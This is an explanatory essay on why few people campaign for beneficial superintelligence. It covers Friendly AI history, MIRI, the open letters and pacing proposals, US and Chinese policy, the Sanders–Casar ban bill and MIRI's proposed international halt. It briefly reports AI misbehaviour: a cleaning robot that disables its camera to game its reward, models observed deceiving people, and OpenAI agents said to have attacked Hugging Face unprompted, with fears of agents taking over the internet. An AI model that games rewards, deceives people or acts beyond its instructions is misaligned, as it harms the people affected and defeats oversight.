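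Yudkowsky gave the example of a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out and use that side. He admitted that real disputes are rarely so simple, and that twenty futurists would give twenty answers about what counts as friendly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised the goal so that, roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agreed.

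In 2001 Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. He opposed regulation and delay. He argued that faster computers would let less skilled people build an AI by brute force but wouldn't help anyone make it Friendly, so each year of waiting would make it more likely that a careless project succeeded first. He also thought a ban would leave the work to fringe groups and rogue states.

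Yudkowsky changed his plans late in 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realising that they would have been deadly. He had assumed that a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong, but intelligence doesn't give a system human morality. An AI built only to be intelligent would pursue whatever goal its design happened to give it. In one standard example, which he had discussed in 2001, an AI told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis turns the whole solar system into computers, killing everyone.

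Yudkowsky had also believed that a project which stopped to work on safety would lose to careless rivals. He now thought this argument overlooked the chance that the careful project might itself kill everyone, and he resolved not to proceed until he knew it was safe. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things, and would probably finish after somebody else had built a powerful AI. Another reader replied that there is no point in building it sooner unless you know the outcome will be good. The leading companies have since worked much as Legg recommended, while MIRI has sided with the other reader.

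From 2013, MIRI's official purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, but according to Timelines this still included building a superintelligence itself "as necessary". That wording still applied when the LessWrong question was asked in 2015. MIRI became more worried in 2017 that such AI might arrive fairly soon, and by 2020 its leaders doubted that anyone's research would succeed in time. It now wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment.

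### Why so few people backed the research

By 2015 MIRI had been raising small sums for years. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and five years later Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans matched them up to $125,000. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell publicly explained why it would not recommend MIRI to donors. There is no reliable count of the people working on the problem in 2015, but the budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute could have paid for perhaps twenty or thirty.

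Support was lacking partly because the institute, the best-known organisation working on Friendly AI, had mostly stopped looking for it. Yudkowsky had never expected much good from public attention. In 2001 he thought public approval might help non-profit projects raise money, but he considered a panic about technology, followed by unworkable laws, a serious danger. The institute ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, but sold it in 2012. In April 2013, two years before the questioner noted the public's lack of interest, it announced that it would do less outreach and more mathematics.

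The research was also hard to join or judge because it consisted largely of mathematics about systems nobody knew how to build. Yudkowsky complained that researchers who said they weren't ready to write code lost the respect of their colleagues. One of his readers compared him to a man who spends his life thinking about the Great American Novel before writing any of it. The comparison was unkind, but donors had little else to judge the work by, because they couldn't test whether the mathematics would make a superintelligence safer.

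A supporter also had to accept four claims: that superintelligence was possible, that it might come soon enough to matter, that it would be dangerous without special effort, and that this research would help. Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a chance of about 6% (0.5⁴). Most people don't campaign on a 6% chance, though an effective altruist might think it was enough with everyone's lives at stake.

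Support grew once researchers found problems they could study in ordinary AI. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and several colleagues discussed an office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for working fast, it may knock over a vase to save time, and if they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera. Researchers could work on such faults, and employers could pay for the work, without believing in superintelligence.

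By 2022 the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other non-technical work. Safety papers accepted at major AI conferences increased more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, and their share of all accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. Funding is harder to measure because companies pay for much of the research. *Field Building Analysis*, a compilation of other estimates, puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

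The AI safety field is still small compared with the AI companies. LinkedIn listed about 26,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026, or roughly 24 for every safety worker. Some of the safety workers are employees of these companies.

### The public documents

A campaign for something close to Friendly AI already existed when the questioner looked for one, but under another name. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" but left out superintelligence. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the idea, had already defined Friendly AI by actions that are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity".

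Later documents range from a company's promises to a call for prohibition. The table also includes the essay that Amodei published in September 2026.

| Document | What its supporters wanted | Who supported it | How it treats superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter on robust and beneficial AI, January 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and good for society | Thousands of people, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and DeepMind's founders | Not mentioned in the letter, but discussed in the attached research agenda |
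| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | 23 principles for research, ethics and long-term questions | Researchers and heads of laboratories, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun | Acceptable only if it serves widely shared ideals and benefits all humanity |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | AGI that benefits everyone, and an end to competition if a safety-conscious rival gets close first | OpenAI | Not mentioned |
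| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Treating the risk as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and many researchers | Not mentioned |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 71,390 people by July 2026, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | Prohibited until the conditions are met |
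| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development | 1,324 employees of AI companies by early August | Not mentioned |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside companies, then coordination between democracies, then worldwide | Amodei, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Wants slower progress without a halt, and self-improving AI only "very carefully, if at all" |

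The signatories of these documents sought public support for making AI safe or beneficial. None of the documents is a call to build superintelligence, though many of the signatories were trying to build it or soon would be.

### A word nobody opposes

Calling for beneficial AI rules out hardly anything, because nobody campaigns for harmful AI. People disagree about how to achieve beneficial AI and whether it includes superintelligence. At Asilomar, a conference centre in California, participants agreed on a set of principles, one of which was that researchers should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that sceptics about existential risk, such as LeCun, accepted the principles. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can accept a principle about how to develop it because they don't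 expect to have to follow it.

This broad agreement allowed people who feared extinction and people who thought the fear silly to fund and publish research together. But it did little to change what AI companies did. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all accepted the Asilomar principle that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and their companies then spent years competing to release more capable models.

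Two documents from 2023 show how a specific request can deter people from signing. Prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's March letter asking for a six-month pause, but Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. In May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a far more alarming statement about extinction, which did not ask them to stop anything. The company leaders seem to have objected less to talk of extinction than to limits on their work. They may also have thought the pause pointless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so pausing then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

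### A ban with conditions

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is much more specific, but signatories could still accept its conditions for opposite reasons. In comments collected by the Future of Life Institute, Bengio described what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the actor Stephen Fry thought a superintelligence would by definition be impossible to understand or control, which would mean nobody could ever meet the safety condition. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", an objection that proof of safety would not answer.

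The prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions are met, which makes them necessary but not sufficient, so a signatory who accepts that both have been met can still want to keep the ban. The statement doesn't specify who decides that scientists agree, or which public must give its support. Suppose that in 2035 nine in ten AI researchers think a particular design is safe, and that most Americans want it but most Indians don't. Bengio, Fry and Harari, who all signed the statement, might then disagree about whether the conditions had been met. Scientists must also agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, not just that it could be, so they would have to trust the people building it as well as the design.

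Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who has since joined OpenAI, objected to the conditions more than to the ban. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, he said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said "never". He didn't see how research could continue under a rule that required proof of safety first, and he feared that enforcing it worldwide would need an organisation with almost unchecked power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was surprised, because he had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, argued that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice.

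People can agree on an aim before they have a law, as Tegmark says, but Ball is right that this law would be unusually hard to write. Researchers could keep studying weaker systems during a ban, but nobody knows exactly how capable a system can become before it is dangerous. One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably few did before people began to use them, but MIRI would answer that people may not get a second try with superintelligence.

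### Agreeing to prepare

The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier asked for even less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't ask for a pause. The statement is therefore open both to people who think a slowdown is urgent and to people who doubt one will ever be necessary but want the option.

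Ball signed, saying he didn't know whether a slowdown would be needed but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* collects other signatories' reasons, which conflict. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping. He hopes for "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and promises to fight any attempt to make a pause permanent. He is the sort of advocate the LessWrong questioner was looking for, but the letter he signed does not mention superintelligence.

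The approach brought in senior people. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. But by the first evening, only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count that thezvi quotes. The others may have disagreed, but they may also have been busy, unaware of the letter or worried about their jobs. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signature list from the first day, lists 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, as anonymous.

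Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought the letter was too soft. He objected to its opening, where the signatories write that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes. He also suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" was meant to be read in two ways. Outsiders would take it to mean models that hack other companies, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity.

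thezvi agreed that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended it, because a blunter letter would have won fewer and less important signatures. He is probably right about the signatures. But a government could satisfy the request by paying for a few years of research on monitoring, and the signatories would still have to argue about when to use the results. Carroll and viemccoy can agree on building a brake, but they are likely to disagree about using it.

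Amodei goes further in his essay and wants companies to slow down now. They would keep training models but take longer to test them. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI becomes that powerful could greatly reduce the danger.

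Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him within days. Companies can accept pacing more easily than prohibition because, if all of them slow down equally, none loses its place and all can keep their long-term aims. A prohibition would require them to abandon superintelligence until the public agreed to it.

### Whether the advocates started the race

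Critics of the safety movement say that it helped to create the companies now racing to build superintelligence. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, and he became one of their first investors. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. In 2011 Amodei joined Karnofsky and Tallinn on a phone call about the institute's work. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

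The pattern has repeated since then. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google, which owned DeepMind, to develop AI safely. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence. All three companies began as safer alternatives and added to the competition.

The technology would probably have advanced without any of them. Large companies began investing heavily in neural networks after one easily won an image-recognition contest in 2012, a success in which the Singularity Institute played no part. But the institute's supporters helped make human-level AI a respectable goal and found money for people who pursued it, so they may well have brought it forward by some years.

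In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei defends Anthropic with what he calls the "Race to the Top" argument. He argues that a company puts pressure on others to copy its responsible practices by showing that they can succeed. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

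thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this a poor bargain, since even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. Amodei also concedes that a company can pull others upwards from second place, only less strongly. This weakens the case for staying in front, though a company that fell far behind would have little influence. Amodei still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

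### Beneficial for whom

The word "beneficial" also leaves open who benefits. A system that cures diseases and puts truck drivers out of work helps patients but harms drivers. The Asilomar participants and OpenAI said that AI should benefit all of humanity, but they didn't explain how to weigh a patient's gain against a driver's loss. Yudkowsky proposed that AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more. Few campaigners have adopted his proposal, perhaps because nobody can check what that would be.

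Somebody also has to decide what counts as a benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, so a slowdown could protect the company's lead. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

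Amodei also wants laws, and his November essay outlines legislation that would require audits and limit how fast AI can improve itself. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set their own standards in the meantime, and that he supports keeping advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. According to Alberto, China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese readers may wonder whether pacing is meant to benefit them.

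Of the seven documents, only the Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition of building superintelligence. That would give the public a say in the decision, but not necessarily a share in what superintelligence produces, and Ron Theusch could still be left without a job even if a majority consented.

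## What do governments ask for instead, and why?

Governments could decide whether anyone builds a superintelligence, but most official AI plans have other aims, such as getting ahead of other countries, growing richer or speeding up science. A government with these aims may help companies that are trying to build a superintelligence, even if it doesn't want one itself.

### Official aims since 2016

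In October 2016 the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The council agreed with most experts in private companies that general AI was at least decades away. It also thought the government should do almost the same things whether or not the long-term fears were justified, because the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems. This advice was reasonable while the technology was distant, but it gets weaker as the technology approaches, because a government that takes the fears seriously might then want to delay or ban superintelligence, which nobody would do just to protect privacy.

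In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came unusually close to advocating superintelligence. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and the second half of that definition describes superintelligence. The commission wanted to get there before China, but the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that it had shown little evidence that China was racing towards the same thing.

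*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also objected that China could hardly miss such a project and would probably rather sabotage it than let the United States gain a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta a few months later.

A year after the commission, President Trump made the same comparison, but for a science programme called the Genesis Mission. He begins his order of 24 November 2025, printed in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), by placing America in a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. In the advance copy released by the Federal Register (2025), he calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate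 AI*, the Department of Energy will combine its supercomputers and data into a platform, train AI models for scientific work, and use the platform to run robotic laboratories. The priorities include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

The White House says scientific progress has stalled despite soaring research budgets, and hopes AI will cut years of research to weeks or months. Supporters of superintelligence promise much the same benefits, but a government that expects to get them from more specialised tools has less reason to want superintelligence. National advantage was still part of the mission's purpose. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, quoted by ExecutiveGov, wanted it to make America "the global leader in artificial intelligence" and to bring new discoveries.

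The administration's wider policy puts national advantage first. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to remove regulations that hinder America's ability to lead. In December 2025, Trump predicted that leadership in AI would promote American security and "dominance across many domains", in an order printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The June 2026 order against burdensome regulation also rules out mandatory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. These policies help companies that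 are trying to build superintelligence, but also companies with other aims, such as writing hospital software.

China's published aims are similar. In 2017 its State Council planned to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Neither document makes superintelligence a target. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Published plans can't rule out a secret programme. Some Chinese companies are also openly more ambitious than the government. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

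The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mostly about economic growth, which the government hopes will come from new data centres and AI in public services.

| Official document | What officials wanted | Main aim | Place of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US science council's report, 2016 | Work on the problems of existing AI | Public benefit and growth | Too distant to affect policy |
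| US-China commission's report, 2024 | A crash programme for AGI | Advantage over China | Included in the definition of AGI |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Fewer rules and more infrastructure | National advantage and growth | Not a stated goal |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | AI tools for national laboratories | Science and national advantage | Not a stated goal |
| China's plans, 2017 and 2025 | A leading industry and wide adoption | Growth and national advantage | Not a stated goal |
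| UK action plan, 2025 | Data centres and AI in public services | Growth | Not a stated goal |

### The order that renamed AI

In September 2026, on the day he addressed the UN General Assembly, Trump said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He may have meant AI in general, since he had already announced that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. If Trump did mean superintelligence literally, he would be the most powerful person to have supported it.

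A week later, on 29 September, Trump made the change official with an executive order, which Hindustan Times printed in full. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Agencies don't have to alter old regulations or contracts. The new term takes the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. That definition covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, so spam filters count as Super Intelligence under the order.

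The official reason for the change is that the name "AI" no longer fits the technology. Trump writes in the order that today's leading systems far exceed what anyone envisioned when scientists coined the term, and that they amplify human ingenuity instead of merely imitating it. "It's very powerful," he said that morning, MeriTalk reported. This might justify renaming the most advanced systems, but it hardly justifies renaming simpler ones such as spam filters.

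Hindustan Times gave another reason, reporting that Trump wanted to improve public perceptions of AI after a backlash over electricity prices and lost jobs. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also describes the order as part of an attempt to rehabilitate AI's image. If so, the term may be a poor choice, since Americans surveyed for the Future of Life Institute in 2025 rejected superhuman AI outright more often than expert-level AI.

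Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. The adviser had to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI and which laws would need amending. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. The administration does not appear to have published a proposal by early December.

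Trump has tried to spread the term beyond the government. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who still uses the old name to be "THE ENEMY", though Arnold & Porter note that he mentioned no penalties. In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. According to the Straits Times, a binding rule would probably require a formal process and might violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

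The White House has used the term "superintelligence" to describe America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services. This new usage could make a ban on superintelligence harder to discuss, because people who learn the word there might reasonably think the ban would close the website.

In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America continues to lead the world, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Despite the force's name, its stated aim is much the same as the 2025 plan's.

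### Legislators who want a ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar use "superintelligence" in its older sense. Sanders described it as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" in a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, promises both a ban and international agreements to prevent anyone else from building it.

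The Standard reports that the bill's temporary pause would generally cover AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies could not train or modify such systems, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call, they would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

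The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Researchers have observed current models deceiving people, so the ban might affect systems far short of superintelligence, depending on how the new department applied the rule.

Sanders wants a ban because he fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, damage to democracy and the financial system, and a future decided by "Big Tech oligarchs". Better alignment might reduce the risk of disaster but would leave the oligarchs in charge. Casar is more hopeful about AI in general and told reporters he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He seems to want those from AI that stops short of superintelligence, which is similar to the Genesis Mission's aim.

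The demands intensified in November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, wanted a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of the party's agenda on "day 1". After Wang's warning on 22 November, she wrote that Congress could not wait until 2027. The same day, Common Dreams reports, Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He urged the new majority to pass the pause, the ban and a national moratorium on data centres.

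They are unlikely to get the ban soon. The incoming Democratic majorities are at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump, who opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, would almost certainly veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Not all Democrats support the ban, either.

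Many legislators want something milder. Lau and colleagues describe a new cross-party caucus whose members hope to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. They also say Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill to require audits and disclosures about AI that helps build its successors. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would produce only voluntary guidelines, according to Common Dreams. Some campaigners also want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

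In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that more than 100 members of Britain's two houses of Parliament had signed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. The signatories warned that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, but they asked for regulation, which the government had already promised. As with the public statements on beneficial AI, the milder request probably attracted people who would not have signed a call for a ban.

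### Why politicians don't campaign for it

A US senator who privately agreed with the LessWrong questioner that a safe superintelligence would be wonderful would still have little reason to campaign for it. The benefits would be spread across the world, and would probably arrive after she had left office. A 40-year-old voter might be willing to wait fifteen years for them, but that is far too long for a senator who faces re-election in six.

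The senator also has to think about blame. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argued that voters notice losses more than gains, so politicians often try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit. Drug regulators face similar incentives. Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. Officials who approve a good drug a year early rarely get medals, because nobody can identify the patients they saved. After an AI disaster short of extinction, the senator's opponents would remember any speech she had made in favour of superintelligence.

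Politicians sometimes back risky technology in an emergency or to beat a rival. In 2020, with people already dying of Covid, Trump's administration paid companies to develop vaccines at great speed. The vaccines arrived within a year, and the administration was eager to take the credit. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were both attempts to beat a rival. There is no similar emergency to justify superintelligence, since people have always died of old age, but the US does have a rival in China. This may be why the US-China commission came closer than any other official body to advocating superintelligence.

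The companies have much more at stake than any voter. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large interests organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. Companies that want to build superintelligence can ask officials directly for the electricity, chips and freedom to continue that they need, so they don't need a public movement in favour of it. The administration is receptive. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies signed the accord, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but is voluntary.

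Citizens can leave the campaigning to others, as Grace's comparison of Friendly AI with national defence suggests. This is true of both sides, since a ban that prevented extinction would also protect people who hadn't campaigned for it. Yet opponents have organised and supporters mostly haven't. Supporters can leave the work to the companies, whereas opponents have no rich industry working on their behalf. Some opponents also have a local grievance. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Hindustan Times, 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Sanders's demand for a data-centre moratorium lets people worried about their electricity bills join a campaign against superintelligence.

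### Rivalry and what voters want

Rivalry with China gives politicians a reason to support faster AI even if they don't want superintelligence. They also risk being accused of losing the race if they slow American companies. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) warns that such a race could lead developers to spend less on safety and accept fewer delays for testing. Each might do so reluctantly, for fear that its rivals would not wait.

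The US government doesn't always behave as if winning mattered most. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped. An administration that saw superintelligence as a decisive weapon would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips needed to build it. Perhaps officials didn't expect superintelligence soon, or perhaps Nvidia's interests prevailed.

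American voters want their country to lead in AI too, but not at the expense of safety. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred fewer rules and the fastest possible development, and 11% were unsure. Republicans supported keeping the rules nearly as much as Democrats did (79% and 88%). But 79% of all respondents thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% wanted both this lead and the safety rules.

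Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt to strengthen America in its competition with China. The think tank had no obvious reason to want a cautious answer. The question was about AI in general, and people who want to stay ahead of China may not want superintelligence. A politician can please most of these voters by promising both leadership and safety, without mentioning superintelligence.

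### Whether a ban could work

Some politicians may avoid the subject because they doubt any ban could be enforced. About two-thirds of Americans expect somebody to build superhuman AI regardless. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a detailed design for a worldwide halt. They want it to last until superintelligence can be built safely, which they think could take decades.

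They argue that no country can stop superintelligence alone. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused as well, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their proposed agreement therefore starts with the United States and China, which would bring in other countries by offering them security and access to AI, or by imposing sanctions.

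The coalition would forbid training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor any training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, and a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, a model from early 2025. People could still use existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

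To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and put them under inspection. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 of these chips running continuously would take two to four years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster would not be much use.

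The coalition would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, a 243-fold reduction that would put it below the level anyone would be monitoring. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

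An obvious objection is that countries would cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without an inspection system, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Scher and colleagues expect the same distrust over AI, so they don't rely on countries to declare their chips honestly. They would combine records from chip factories with spying, measurements of electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. A large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Since a better algorithm is much easier to hide, Scher and colleagues would also interview the researchers capable of finding one, who they think number at most tens of thousands.

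Whether a country would want to cheat depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose the US government values a safe American victory at 100, a joint pause at 60, a safe Chinese victory at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose it also puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if one country races alone and 70% if both race and cut corners. If both race and neither is ahead, a safe outcome is equally likely to be an American or a Chinese victory, so it is worth 60 on average. With these invented numbers, the American choices have the following expected values.

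| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 60 | 10 |
| United States races | 50 | 18 |

The United States does best by pausing if China pauses and by racing if China races. If *r* is the probability that China pauses, the United States should pause when 60*r* + 10(1 − *r*) is greater than 50*r* + 18(1 − *r*), which is true when *r* is above 8/18, or about 44%. With these payoffs, inspections might be enough, because neither country would want to cheat once it trusted the other. But if the US government puts the risk of racing alone at only 10%, racing alone is worth 90, and it would want to cheat even if it were certain that China had stopped. The treaty would then also need penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating.

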